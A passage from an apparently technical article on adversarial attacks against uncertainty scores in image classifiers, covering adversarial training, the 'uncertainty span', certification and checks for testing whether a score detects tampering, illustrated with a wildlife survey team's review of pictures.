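Ledda and colleagues are more optimistic. They argue that adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs altered to change its answer, also protects the uncertainty score. For two classes and unlimited data, let z be the true probability of one class, and let β be how far an attacker can move the predicted probability. They show that the network then predicts

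z − β(2z − 1)

instead of z. If z is 0.9 and β is 0.2, the prediction for an unaltered input is 0.74, and its entropy is 0.573 nats instead of 0.325. The network becomes underconfident, so an attacker who wants a low entropy has further to go. Raising the entropy to its maximum also becomes harder, because with two classes the maximum lies exactly where the predicted class changes, and the training makes that point harder to reach.

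They tested 23 adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and measured how far an attack could lower and raise the entropy of the network's prediction for each image. They call the distance between the two extremes the uncertainty span. The span is useful because it covers both goals of a score attack without assuming a particular threshold.

However, a higher starting entropy helps less than the argument suggests. Entropy rises on familiar pictures too, so the survey team would have to raise its threshold to avoid flagging them, and the attacker would again need a smaller reduction in entropy. Even with a narrower span, entropy can separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs poorly, and Kopetzki and colleagues measured that separation. The tests also used the entropy of a single softmax output. Ledda and colleagues note that robust networks with a proper measure of model uncertainty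 are hard to find.

*Towards Certification of Uncertainty* (2024) demonstrates attacks that make confidence scores unreliable without changing accuracy, even for classifiers trained to resist label attacks. It proposes also certifying calibration, with a limit on how unreliable the confidence scores can become.

In *Dynamic ensemble selection based on Deep Neural Network Uncertainty Estimation*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2023) defend against attacks by training several Dirichlet networks on ordinary and altered images and, for each input, using only those with the lowest differential entropy. They report greater robustness without a loss of accuracy. But attackers can target differential entropy too, so a convincing test would have to attack the selection as well as the predicted class.

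### What a defender can rely on

A high uncertainty score is still a good reason to inspect an image, but a low score doesn't show that nobody has tampered with it, whether the score comes from an ensemble, a Bayesian network or a Dirichlet network. If outsiders can alter the input, mutual information isn't enough on its own to detect tampering.

A certificate can justify more trust for an individual picture if the certified radius covers the changes an attacker could plausibly make. *Integrating uncertainty quantification into randomized smoothing based robustness guarantees* (Däubener, Krueger and colleagues, 2024) combines such certificates with rejecting uncertain inputs. For the survey team, the most useful guarantee would be that any change within the radius either leaves the animal's name the same or sends the picture to the biologist, although this would not show that the original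 name was right.

Any claim that a score detects attacks needs a test against someone who knows the score and how the team uses it. Feng and colleagues recommend several checks, most of which also apply to Dirichlet networks:

- **Attack the output that the team uses.** For an ensemble, this is the average prediction, not one randomly chosen network. The test should target the class and the score together, because an attacker who changes only the class may leave the score high by accident.
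- **Look for faults in the attack.** Common ones are a second softmax, normalization that changes during testing, and numerical errors that leave the attack with no direction to follow.
- **Increase the size of the change until the classifier fails.** If it never does, the attack is probably broken. A many-step attack that does less damage than a single-step one is another warning sign.

The results should include accuracy and the chance level at every radius, because AUC-PR alone understated how well the Posterior Network's score performed and overstated the benefit of smoothing. The team should also fix its threshold on unaltered pictures and then report two error rates, one for altered pictures that escape review and one for familiar pictures that an attack sends to review. Kopetzki and colleagues altered one group at a time, but a real attacker could alter both at once.

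Ledda and colleagues' uncertainty span runs from the lowest to the highest score that an attack can produce for a picture. If the threshold lies within this span, the attacker can decide whether the biologist sees the picture. The share of pictures for which this is true is easier to interpret than the average span.

The survey team can also defend against attacks without relying on the score, by having the biologist check a random sample of the pictures that the classifier accepted. If an attacker has altered 5% of the accepted pictures, a sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one altered picture, however low the mutual information of the altered pictures is.
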